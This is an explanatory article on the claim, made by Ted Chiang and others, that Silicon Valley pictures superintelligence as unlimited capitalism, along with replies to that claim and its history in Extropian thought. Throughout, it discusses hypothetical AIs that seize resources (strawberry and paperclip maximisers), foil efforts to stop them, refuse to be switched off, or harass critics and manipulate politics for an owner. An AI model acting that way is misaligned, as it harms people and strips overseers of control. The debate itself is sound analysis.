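# Silicon Valley's picture of superintelligence as unlimited capitalism: its origins and its critics

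## Superintelligence, venture capital and the claim that one mirrors the other

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Executives and investors in Silicon Valley have described it both as a danger to civilisation and as the source of the largest market in history. Their critics hold that the machine in these descriptions resembles a certain kind of company, one that pursues a single goal without limit and leaves no room for competitors.

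The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang stated this view most sharply in a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He argued that technologists expect a superintelligent AI to pursue its goal without restraint, grow exponentially and destroy every rival because the companies around them already behave that way. Silicon Valley's idea of superintelligence, he wrote, is "no-holds-barred capitalism".

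### Superintelligence, AGI and the intelligence explosion

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the companies that now pursue it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined the term as performance greatly above the human level in virtually all domains of interest, a threshold many writers now use. As the engineers' association IEEE notes in *Hyper intelligence*, "virtually all" excludes a program that beats people only at a bounded set of tasks.

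Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed a stricter definition. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), they reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They compare a workforce of that size to a whole research field or a large corporation.

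Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a nearer target than superintelligence and means an AI that can do most intellectual work a human can. Definitions differ in the details. Genewein and colleagues mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses an economic test in its founding charter, which defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above the human level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the case for and against economic tests. Such tests tie an abstract debate to the effect on work, which society cares about and can measure. But economic value is not a property of a mind, and whether a machine replaces a worker depends on its price and how much supervision it needs as well as on what it can do. The wording is also somewhat vague, since, as *Artificial General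 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, nobody has fixed which tasks qualify or how many make up "most".

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) discusses a cruder test from leaked documents, in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft made $100 billion of profit the condition for declaring AGI. The figure is weak evidence that either company's engineers equate intelligence with money, because two business partners need a condition that an accountant can check.

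Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for what would follow his machine. AI able to improve AI would make progress accelerate sharply, to a degree that depends on the strength of the feedback. Under exponential growth a quantity doubles at fixed intervals, while under hyperbolic growth the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity, so the intervals shrink. Suppose that AI capability *A* grows in proportion to its own square, so that d*A*/d*t* = *kA*². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical process can keep this up. Genewein and colleagues think some stretch of such growth is possible, but that in finite systems frictions usually bend the curve into an S long before it reaches infinity. It is unknown at what point those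 frictions would begin for AI research.

Good's argument does not involve investors, but they have contributed substantially to AI's growth over the past decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI has risen about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times. If spending stayed flat, the yearly gain would drop from about elevenfold to 4.5-fold.

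As of December 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. One system translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI has also solved hard problems in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. The leading AI firms have begun to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

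### Venture capital and the size of a market

Companies sell shares to the public late in their lives. A young company usually has no profits and little to offer a bank as security, so it sells part of itself to a venture capital fund. It may still need outside money after it has grown. Primack (2026) explained in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that even the largest AI companies want more investment because their revenue, though large, has not kept pace with their spending.

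Venture capitalists invest in many young companies, expecting a few enormous successes to pay for the failures. In *The Firms that Fueled Big Tech*, Sebastian Mallaby calls this pattern the Power Law. Roughly 20 per cent of a fund's investments bring in 80 per cent of its returns, though he thinks the true split is probably closer to 10 and 90 or 5 and 95. The average return is therefore a poor guide to how a typical company will perform, because a few outliers account for most of it.

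A hypothetical fund invests $5 million in each of twenty companies, $100 million in all. Twelve fail. Six return the original stake, for a total of $30 million. One returns ten times its stake, $50 million, and one returns forty times, $200 million. The fund nearly triples its money, but without the last company's return it would lose a fifth of its investment.

A fund with these odds has reason to turn down businesses that most owners would be glad to have. A company that doubles in value over ten years adds $10 million to the fund above, which makes little difference to its overall return. The partners need to find the one company that returns forty times their investment, and they need it to grow before the fund's term ends and keep its profits afterwards. So venture investors favour fast growth and, because competition tends to reduce profits, markets that one firm can dominate. They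 can accept a high rate of failure in exchange. Their preference can determine which companies survive, but the arithmetic of a fund cannot establish whether it also shapes how people imagine superintelligence.

An investor who needs one giant success has to ask how large a company could become. The usual measure is its total addressable market, the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer in its markets. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, put its own at $28.5 trillion in the prospectus for its share sale, with $26.5 trillion of that from AI (Axios, *SpaceX's galaxy math*, 2026). The total is about a quarter of the world's yearly output. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, called the figure "farcical". Three months later, Nolan reported a figure of $30 trillion for Anthropic (*Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, 2026).

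Such figures are upper limits and a poor guide to what happens. In 2019 Uber reached $5.7 trillion by counting nearly every journey in 175 countries, including those on public transport. Amazon's 1997 prospectus mentioned only the world book market, about $90 billion, and the company outgrew it. The measure is relevant to Chiang's claim because, to calculate it, a company has to suppose that it wins the whole market, even if nobody in the firm expects that to happen.

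### Three senses of "unlimited"

Critics mean more by unlimited capitalism than winning everything, and Chiang's essay alone contains three separate ideas. The first is conduct without outside restraint. Chiang complains that governments leave internet companies almost unregulated and that the people who forecast dangerous AI dismiss the idea of an off switch. The second is accumulation without end, which he illustrates with Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the surface of the Earth in strawberry fields. The third is a single winner taking every market, the "absolute monopoly" that Chiang takes to be every start-up's dream.

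These can occur separately. A municipal water company may control its whole market but have almost no freedom in how it behaves. Small restaurants on a street that no inspector visits can do as they like, but none of them dominates, and most of the owners will never want a second restaurant. Even the venture fund is less insatiable than its reputation suggests, because it has to sell its holdings and pay its backers by a certain date. An owner who reinvests the profits and never cashes out is a better fit for endless accumulation.

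The same holds for imagined machines. An AI could pursue strawberries without limit and still be restrained by working controls. A large population of AIs could compete hard and grow quickly without any one of them winning. Genewein and colleagues, who work inside the industry, describe a future like this, in which many diverse systems organise themselves through something like a market. They also describe one in which vast numbers of near-identical copies share what they know and cooperate extremely closely. This collective could dominate everything despite looking nothing like a market inside, whereas the market version looks capitalist but has no monopolist. They also insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation would still limit it. A critic who says that Silicon Valley pictures "unlimited capitalism" therefore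 has to specify which limit is missing and whose picture it is missing from.

### Four claims that critics often run together

Critics have drawn at least four different conclusions, often within the same essay, from the claim that a superintelligent machine resembles a company.

Chiang's main claim is psychological. Technologists, he wrote, have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander recognised this as the concept of projection, in which people attribute to others what they would rather not see in themselves, and objected to it in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Projection happens in particular minds, and likeness alone cannot prove it, because a determined reader can find likenesses nearly anywhere. Proof would require evidence of who first held the picture and when,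 what surroundings they worked in, and whether people far from the start-up world imagined something different. Even proof of projection would not refute the forecast, since people can arrive at a true belief for bad reasons.

A second group of critics is more interested in who gains. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI's promoters make promises about a future too distant for anyone to check now, and that these promises hold investors' attention while strengthening private firms against democratic oversight. This argument doesn't require an unconscious motive or insincerity, since a founder may believe every word and still profit. The relevant evidence is in prospectuses, funding rounds and lobbying records, and above all in whether investors committed money because of the promises. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on industry leaders'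 statements and documents, which are good evidence of what they promised but much weaker evidence of what persuaded investors. Chiang considered the idea that the warnings about AI were a deliberate distraction and rejected it, because Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would have had the most to gain from such a trick and was not worried about AI at all.

Competition may also select for this picture of superintelligence, or for machines that fit it, whatever anyone believes. If investors back founders who promise to take the whole market, those founders will run the large companies, including the ones who privately find the promise silly. If customers and generals prefer the AI that pursues its task most relentlessly, developers will build more of that kind. Chiang comes close to this argument when he writes that capitalism does not reward executives for stepping back to ask whether their course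 is wise. A test would compare firms over time to see whether the restrained ones lost money, staff or customers, and whether regulation changed the result. The sample would have to include failed companies, which is difficult because they leave few records.

Selection and projection have nearly opposite implications for how much to fear AI. If people in Silicon Valley are only describing themselves when they imagine a frightening machine, the fear loses much of its support. But if competition favours relentless agents, it could produce such a machine, and the likeness to capitalism becomes a reason to take the fear seriously. An essay that shifts between the two explanations can appear to both dismiss the danger and explain it.

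The boldest of the four claims is that capital or the corporation is already a superintelligence. Chiang wrote that machines without insight already surround us and that we call them corporations. Alexander agreed with much of this. On Slate Star Codex, he described modern companies and future AIs as two types of non-human optimiser, each of which pursues its goal and ignores the rest of what people value, but he denied that the comparison gave any reason to doubt that dangerous AI could exist. The dispute is partly about facts, such as whether a company with quarrelling departments pursues one goal, and partly about what "superintelligence" means. A large company can do many things that no individual can, which might make it a superintelligence under a loose definition. Genewein and colleagues' definition excludes it, because they require a superintelligence to outperform an organisation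 of about that size.

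## Ted Chiang's argument and the replies to it

BuzzFeed News published Chiang's essay on 18 December 2017 in a series about the forces that had shaped the year. Elon Musk had given Vanity Fair his example of a deadly strawberry-picking AI that spring, and in the summer he told American state governors that AI put civilisation itself at risk. Chiang wanted to know why so many technologists took seriously a scenario that most people find absurd. His answer has six steps:

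1. Technologists fear an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal to the point of catastrophe. Musk's strawberry picker gets there by redesigning itself again and again.
2. Start-ups pursue monopoly in the same way, or would if they could.
3. The idea of superintelligence is so vague that people could imagine it in almost any form "with equal justification". It might be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems humans can't follow.
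4. The imagined AI lacks insight, by which Chiang means the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. Corporations lack it too, because capitalism teaches the people who run them to let the market decide what is good.
5. Nobody outside can stop the imagined AI, and hardly anybody regulates internet companies.
6. Technologists have therefore modelled the AI on themselves without noticing, and the devil they fear has their own excesses.

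Most of the evidence in the essay concerns the companies. Chiang writes that when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then took the payments straight from their earnings. He quotes Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", and traces the industry's dislike of regulation to a 1996 manifesto in which John Perry Barlow denied that governments had any jurisdiction over cyberspace. These examples are evidence about Uber, Facebook and the politics of their founders, but not about what a superintelligent machine would do. Chiang nevertheless concludes that fears of superintelligence reflect no real threat, only "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue".

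Chiang ruled out the possibility that warnings about AI were a deliberate ploy because Zuckerberg was calm about AI. That reason would be harder to give now that companies selling AI issue some of the loudest warnings. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argues that the narrative leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit", though a firm can profit from a warning it believes.

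Chiang asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, without calling for an end to it, and to accept that a larger market share does not justify ignoring everything else. This request is hard to reconcile with his claim that the market erodes the capacity for such reflection in the people who run companies. Regulation, which he also complains is absent, would at least not depend on executives changing their minds.

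### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex in January 2018. He thought the comparison between AI and companies was a good one but objected to the conclusion Chiang drew from it. People often borrow metaphors from science, he wrote, and call the Pentagon's budget a black hole. But when astronomers were unsure whether black holes existed, nobody cited the Pentagon's budget as evidence that they did not. He considered Chiang's case worse than this because companies and AIs work in similar ways. A fusion power plant would likewise work like a star, and nobody concludes from the existence of stars that fusion plants are impossible, since stars, if anything, show that fusion works.

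Alexander was also wary of the diagnosis. As a psychiatrist, he had met amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that the hatred is really her own, and are shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children. He made up several such readings to show how easy they are to invent. In one, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because his fame was helping physics departments suck resources away from the humanities. In another, Watson and Crick pictured a molecule with two intertwined strands because they worked closely together.

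Probability theory makes the objection more precise. A likeness supports the charge of projection only so far as we would expect to find it more often when people are projecting than when they are not:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(likeness | projection) ÷ P(likeness | no projection)

Suppose an inventive essayist would find a striking likeness 95 per cent of the time if projection were at work and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so finding a likeness should raise a 20 per cent suspicion of projection to only 21 per cent. Chiang's comparison is somewhat stronger evidence than that, because companies and imagined AIs share features that matter, such as the neglect of everything outside one goal, whereas Alexander's parodies rely on puns. But Alexander can explain those shared features without projection, since he counts both companies and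 AIs as optimisers.

Alexander's last objection is historical. The theory of AI risk came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who Alexander believed was living in Chicago at the time, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Where people live is weak evidence of what influenced them, and there is more to the history of who developed and funded the theory. Still, Chiang offers no competing history. He could make the weaker claim that start-up culture explains why billionaires found the theory so congenial. That is plausible, but the theory could be sound even if it appealed to their vanity.

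The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sided with Alexander within days. Häggström (2018), in *Two excellent contemporary writers*, reduced Chiang's essay to one inference: AI and capitalism both pursue goals that fit human welfare badly, but capitalism exists and superintelligent AI does not, so only capitalism is a real danger. He called this a non sequitur, and he was right, since it can be reasonable to worry about something that does not exist yet. But his summary leaves out a reason Chiang gave for thinking the danger remote. Chiang argued that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play the board game Go better than anyone alive, were of no use in the physical world, and that no robot could walk into a stranger's kitchen and scramble eggs. This reason is weaker now that software agents can do a day's skilled programming, which requires no physical abilities.

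### Was Chiang writing about AI at all?

Several early commenters on Alexander's post thought he had missed the point. Komponisto read Chiang's essay as claiming that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that tech billionaires think AI is dangerous. On that reading, the essay contains no argument against AI risk. Danielsodash thought Chiang was using Musk's fear to examine business, and suggested that everyone worry about both. Yodelyak argued that the companies most likely to build a runaway AI are those that put money first, so a less mercenary society would also be safer from AI.

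Some early readers took the essay the same way. Two days after it appeared, Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) presented it as a warning that "predatory capitalism" might destroy life on Earth.

The defence fits most of what Chiang wrote, but not his statement that the fears reflect no real threat or his assurance that nobody need worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division. Those are claims about AI and need their own support. Without them, the essay still criticises large technology companies for behaving like badly designed machines, and a reader could accept all of that criticism and still fear superintelligence.

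### When the origin of a belief counts against it

People make a genetic argument when they judge a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Logic textbooks usually list this as a mistake. The handbook chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) describes the error as advocating a conclusion solely on the basis of its origin.

The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry thinks the textbooks are too strict. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), he begins with a case where they are right. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this against other countries' bans. The argument was worthless because doctors had plenty of independent evidence that smoking kills. Similarly, if someone can prove that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter whether they learned this while drunk, from a Nazi mathematics teacher.

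With a Ouija board, by contrast, people at a séance rest their hands on a cup, which spells out messages although nobody feels that they are pushing it. Psychologists found that tiny unconscious muscle movements push the cup. Its movement is therefore no longer evidence of ghosts, and since the participants had no other evidence, they have no reason left to believe in them. Boudry uses the philosopher Guy Kahane's term "off-track" for processes like this one, which do not track the truth.

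Yudkowsky arrived at much the same rule in *The Genetic Fallacy*, where he writes that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over psychoanalysing the people involved. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring shape of benzene in a dream, but the dream stopped mattering once experiments had confirmed the shape. As a founder of the theory that Chiang attacks, Yudkowsky has an obvious interest in this rule, but rejecting it for that reason would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

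A genetic argument against AI risk, which tries to discredit the belief by its origins, therefore has to show that start-up culture produced the belief, that it would have done so whether or not the belief was true, and that believers have no other good reason for it. Alexander disputes the first claim. The second is easy to grant, because a founder who assumes that everybody wants a monopoly will assume the same of a machine, whatever machines are like. Chiang's only support for the third is his remark that superintelligence could take almost any form, and without it his comparisons between superintelligence and capitalism would not help his argument.

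Alexander pointed out that Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming, and that Hollywood has turned out to harbour some appalling conduct, yet nobody infers that the warming is a projection of the celebrities' guilt. He maintained that this example sounds sillier than Chiang's essay only because we are already convinced about the climate. But we are convinced because scientists have measured the warming, whereas the case for dangerous superintelligence in 2018 consisted mainly of reasoning about machines that nobody had built. Chiang's suspicion is therefore fair unless that reasoning is good.

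### Could a superintelligence take any form?

A commenter called Sniffnoy noticed that this was the one place where Chiang argued about AI itself. Chiang's sentence combines a complaint about a word with a prediction. The complaint is fair, and people have since used the word even more loosely. Merchant reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that artificial intelligence would officially be "Super Intelligence" from then on. But a vague word does not make every outcome equally likely, just as forecasters know roughly which roofs are at risk from a storm even though "storm" is vague too.

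Stricter definitions of superintelligence don't help Chiang's opponents either. Bostrom's definition, like the later one from Google DeepMind, specifies what a superintelligence can do but not what it would want. Theorists of AI risk accept this. Their orthogonality thesis is that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal, including a silly one. They also argue that machines with very different goals would behave alike in some respects, because more resources and less interference help with nearly all goals. The variety of forms Chiang describes is therefore half of the theory he is attacking. To reach his conclusion, he would have to show that machines with different goals would behave differently in those respects too.

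His own examples make this difficult. MrBubu, another of Alexander's commenters, pointed out that an AI that cared only about proving theorems, and had the power, would turn the atoms of our bodies into extra brain for itself. A commenter called petealexharris observed that if a billion forms are equally likely, only someone who lacked imagination could think most of them safe to live beside. Another, Peter, added that building a harmless AI mathematician in one laboratory does not stop another laboratory from building a dangerous machine. If one design in ten is dangerous and twenty groups each build one independently, the chance that all twenty are safe is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real laboratories copy one another, but not knowing what form superintelligence will take is still a poor reason to worry less about it.

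Chiang also doubts the strawberry scenario because a truly intelligent machine ought to see that covering the planet in fruit is in nobody's interest. The philosopher Catherine Stinson develops this thought in *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter for a book on Chiang's philosophy. She considers Bostrom's version, in which the AI makes paperclips, and finds it puzzling that a machine could understand people well enough to foil every attempt to stop it but not well enough to grasp that they have enough paperclips. She suspects that the doomsayers shift between fearing that the machine will choose its own values and fearing that it will carry out a foolish order without hesitation. She argues that a superintelligence must, by definition, be able to choose goals and think about values.

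A machine that could outplan everyone but never questioned its goal would not be a superintelligence by Stinson's definition, but it would be no less dangerous. Alexander makes a related point about Facebook, whose employees know that friends like to meet in person, although nothing in the company's incentives makes it act on that knowledge. If Chiang is right that corporations behave as though they had no insight, then an organisation full of insightful people can still pursue a bad goal blindly, and his best example counts against his hope that intelligence brings moderation. Experiments are needed to determine whether actual AI systems hold to their goals in this way.

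A critic could improve on Chiang's argument by addressing the reasons for the theory as well as the belief in it. Boudry says the psychology of religion does something similar, explaining both why people believe in God and why arguments for God's existence appeal to them. A critic of the theory could trace its idea of a rational agent, which always wants more of whatever it wants, back to economics and then show that the idea fits machines badly, which Chiang does not attempt.

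### Children in a tent, and apes in a hierarchy

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and caustic observer of his own trade, suggested before Chiang did that the industry was frightening itself. He made the argument in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, which he published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence*. He opened with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. They could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands minds that well, so Cegłowski proposed judging the fear of AI both on its merits and by looking at the people who hold it. If strangers in robes came to the door with an unanswerable case that a UFO was on its way, most people would still count the robes as a reason for doubt.

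Cegłowski's inside arguments fill some of the gaps in Chiang's. He argues that intelligence may not be a quantity that anything can maximise, and that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a real paperclip AI might spend its days writing poems about paperclips. He also says that the cleverest person he ever met was a room-mate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. This example shows that intelligence need not bring ambition, but it is less reassuring as a forecast, because a company that had paid for an AI and got an unambitious one would discard it and build another.

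Cegłowski thought that Silicon Valley's believers in superintelligence were using a list in Bostrom's book as a guide to self-improvement, which he called "AI cosplay". The list gives six skills that an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and manipulating people. His main example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Cegłowski compared such people to nine-year-olds camping in the back yard who cast their own shadows on the tent with a torch and mistake them for a monster.

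The image anticipates Chiang's devil, but Cegłowski explains the resemblance between founders and the imagined AI differently. He describes a loop in which clever people imagine a godlike machine like themselves and then begin to act like it. If he is right, the belief produces some of the resemblance, and that part can't be evidence of where the belief began. The loop also makes his social criticism harsher than Chiang's, since the idea would be doing damage before anyone had built the machine.

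The psychologist Steven Pinker also has a projection theory, but it doesn't involve capitalism. In a video for Big Think, he called the fear of a robot takeover a projection of alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans it came from natural selection, a competitive process that bundled reasoning with the urge to dominate rivals and accumulate resources. Engineers who build a reasoning machine have no reason to include those urges.

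This argument is better than Chiang's because it addresses intelligence itself, regardless of who is worried about it. Its weakness is that it answers a fear of ambitious machines, while the strawberry picker has no goal beyond strawberries. Readers on the Alignment Forum raised this in response to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, complaining that Pinker had been in the debate for years without engaging with the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources. Stinson mentions gorillas as grounds for hope, since many people make some sacrifice to protect them. But people can endanger gorillas without hating them or seeing them as rivals, for example by clearing a forest to plant oil palms.

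Pinker calls the paperclip case self-refuting because it requires people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. It also requires an AI that can rearrange matter yet misunderstands a simple request. The first point depends on how carefully competing companies test what they build, which is the sort of thing Chiang was worried about.

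The theories that people project something familiar onto superintelligence weaken one another. Chiang sees a company in the imagined AI, and Pinker sees a dominant ape. Cegłowski compares believers to children looking at their own shadows, and elsewhere in his talk he sees a god in the AI. Each comparison fits fairly well. One fantasy may have several sources, but if all the comparisons are convincing, they mainly show that an all-powerful being with a single purpose resembles many things.

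### Chiang's later position

Chiang later relied less on the projection argument. In March 2021 he addressed the theory directly in a New Yorker article, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang argued an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. The same month, in an interview with Ezra Klein for The New York Times, he predicted that software would progress slowly from the level of an amoeba through those of ants, mice and dogs, with no sudden leap past humans. He thought we were more likely to be cruel to conscious machines than to be harmed by them. AI has not developed in the order he predicted, since it could prove theorems and write programs before anyone could say whether it had reached the level of a mouse.

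Klein asked Chiang what the fear of a murderous superintelligence reflected. Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". As a test, he suggested imagining that the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark, with universal health care, free college and perhaps a basic income, and asking how much a new technology would still worry you. This is a good test for the fear of losing one's job, since much of what people dread about unemployment is poverty. It does little to address Musk's strawberry example, because a Danish laboratory could lose control of a machine just as a Californian one could. A gentler economy might also make laboratories more careful, but that is a separate argument. Chiang was also explaining everybody's fears here, whereas in 2017 he had been explaining those of billionaires.

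Chiang (2023), in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, turned to AI's effects. He compared AI to the management consultancy, which companies hire when they want to lay people off and say that an independent expert advised it. He now defined capitalism as an arrangement in which people with money can profit from the efforts of others. This definition is broader than the unrestrained, monopoly-seeking kind he had attacked before, and it also covers employers in Denmark. He noted that American output per head had almost doubled since 1980 while median household income lagged far behind. He remained unconvinced that AI would develop its own goals and refuse to be switched off. He argued that capitalism is the machine that resists being switched off, and the doomsday he feared was corporations using AI to ruin workers and the environment for the sake of their shareholders.

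In a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), Chiang imagines an AI that obeys its owners perfectly and keeps checking that it has understood them. He says it could easily do as much harm as McKinsey has. Building an AI that proposes only decent solutions wouldn't solve the problem, he argues, just as founding a kinder consultancy wouldn't stop the harm McKinsey does. Large companies would still hire McKinsey because its advice does more for the share price. This argument rests on what customers choose to buy, so it holds regardless of technologists' psychology. It would fail if the law forbade the harmful advice, or if the ruthless product cost its buyers more in lawsuits and lost staff than it earned them.

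Chiang still holds this view. He told the novelist Charlie Jane Anders in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026) that it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it helps labour against capital. Schneier has since distinguished AI's technological problems from its capitalism problems, a distinction Chiang tends to blur. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), Schneier recommends stronger antitrust enforcement, fairer taxes on profits and a legal duty to people other than majority shareholders. He says these reforms address problems with capitalism that AI makes worse but that are not specific to the technology.

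The selection argument also brings Chiang closer to the people he mocked in 2017. He wrote in the McKinsey essay that it will always be possible to build an AI that pursues shareholder value above all else, and that most companies will prefer it to one with principles. Its buyers would have given such a machine its goal, so it would not need to develop one of its own. Stinson describes a similar case, in which a technology magnate commissions a hive of bots to increase his company's share of the world's wealth. The bots divert rivals' traffic, harass critics and help to install politicians who will sell him lithium and cobalt cheaply. She thinks this is more likely than the paperclip scenario and says that much of it has already happened. She also expects that the bots would still need human help, at least with updates and servers. If they needed less of it, her hive would closely resemble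 Musk's strawberry picker, except that it would pursue money instead of strawberries.

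## Market futurism and the people who paid for AI research

Alexander answered Chiang partly by pointing out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky worked out the theory of dangerous superintelligence before the tycoons took it up. But technologists in California had been combining belief in free markets with hopes for superhuman minds since the late 1980s, and some of the region's richest investors later paid for AI research. If Chiang is right about the origins of this picture of superintelligence, it should have come from these technologists and investors.

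### The Californian Ideology

In 1995 two English media theorists, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, gave the politics of the early internet a lasting name in *The Californian Ideology*, an essay for Mute magazine. They argued that Silicon Valley's writers and entrepreneurs had combined the 1960s counterculture's distrust of authority with the American right's faith in markets, though these beliefs usually oppose each other. A hopeful technological determinism held the two together, since anyone who believed that computer networks would automatically free people had no need to choose between them. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money had built much of what the entrepreneurs credited to the market, including the internet itself.

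Barbrook discussed the debt his and Cameron's essay owes to Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* with Schneider in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023). Like Chiang, Barbrook and Cameron explained a set of beliefs by the position of the people who held them. They wrote about politics, where interests often do explain opinions, and said little about how an advanced machine would behave. They did suggest that the search for AI revealed a wish for a golem, a strong and loyal slave. This is nearly the opposite of Chiang's devil, which obeys nobody.

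John Perry Barlow, whose manifesto Chiang blamed for the industry's dislike of regulation, also fits Chiang's argument poorly. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) addressed governments as "weary giants of flesh and steel", but his immediate complaint was censorship. President Clinton had just signed a telecommunications law that, according to Barlow's covering message, set a $250,000 penalty for using a common swear word on the internet. Someone can oppose that law and still want strict rules on car loans. Barlow also called cyberspace the new home of "Mind", but he meant the people who met there.

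### The Extropians and the market as a model of mind

The Extropians wrote about superhuman minds. They were a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, mostly American, around the English philosopher Max More. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) listed five commitments. One was "Boundless Expansion", which meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, removing political and biological limits, and spreading through the universe without end. Another was "Spontaneous Order", a preference for decentralised and voluntary coordination, which More thought the free market embodied.

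*Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991) takes the idea of spontaneous order from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom it cites. In Hayek's best-known example, from 1945, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why. No official has to collect the facts, many of which the people involved could not have put into words. More applied this reasoning to evolution, language and the brain, and he hoped to build AI along the same lines. He described "agoric" computer systems, in which programs own their data and bid against one another for memory, paying more at busy times. He expected such markets to coordinate the many agents that would make up an artificial mind.

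More had therefore pictured superintelligence as a kind of capitalism a quarter of a century before Chiang's essay. But his picture differs greatly from Musk's strawberry picker, which has one goal and one plan for the whole planet. More held that a market economy has no goal of its own and merely gives people room to pursue theirs, and that no central planner could coordinate an economy, however powerful its data processing. A machine that tried to run the Earth as one strawberry farm would therefore face the difficulties that defeated Soviet planners. Extropians who accepted this argument had less reason than most people to believe in the kind of superintelligence Chiang describes.

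More soon dropped the free-market doctrine but kept the wish for endless growth. The economist Robin Hanson, a member of the group's mailing list, told him in July 1996 that he had trouble seeing why spontaneous order was so central (the message is in the list's archive). In the third version of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society" and wrote that Extropians attached themselves to no particular economic structure as an ultimate end. He also changed "Boundless Expansion" to "Perpetual Progress" but kept the words about advancing without end.

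### Superintelligence far from the start-ups

Alexander separates Oxford from California too sharply, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego mathematician and science fiction writer, was another link. More's reading list included Vinge's story "The Ungoverned", set in a Kansas without a government. In a 1993 paper for a NASA conference, Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and end the human era soon afterwards, an event he called the Singularity. The inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil later made the word famous by arguing that technical advances help produce further advances, citing the falling price of computation as his main evidence.

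However, Vinge took the central mechanism from Good and quoted him at length. Good had broken German codes during the war, and when he published his argument in 1965 he held posts at an Oxford college and a government computing laboratory. The greedy strawberry-picking machine also has an academic predecessor, whose goal was a proof that nobody could sell. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that a program set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might seize all the Earth's resources to build itself bigger computers.

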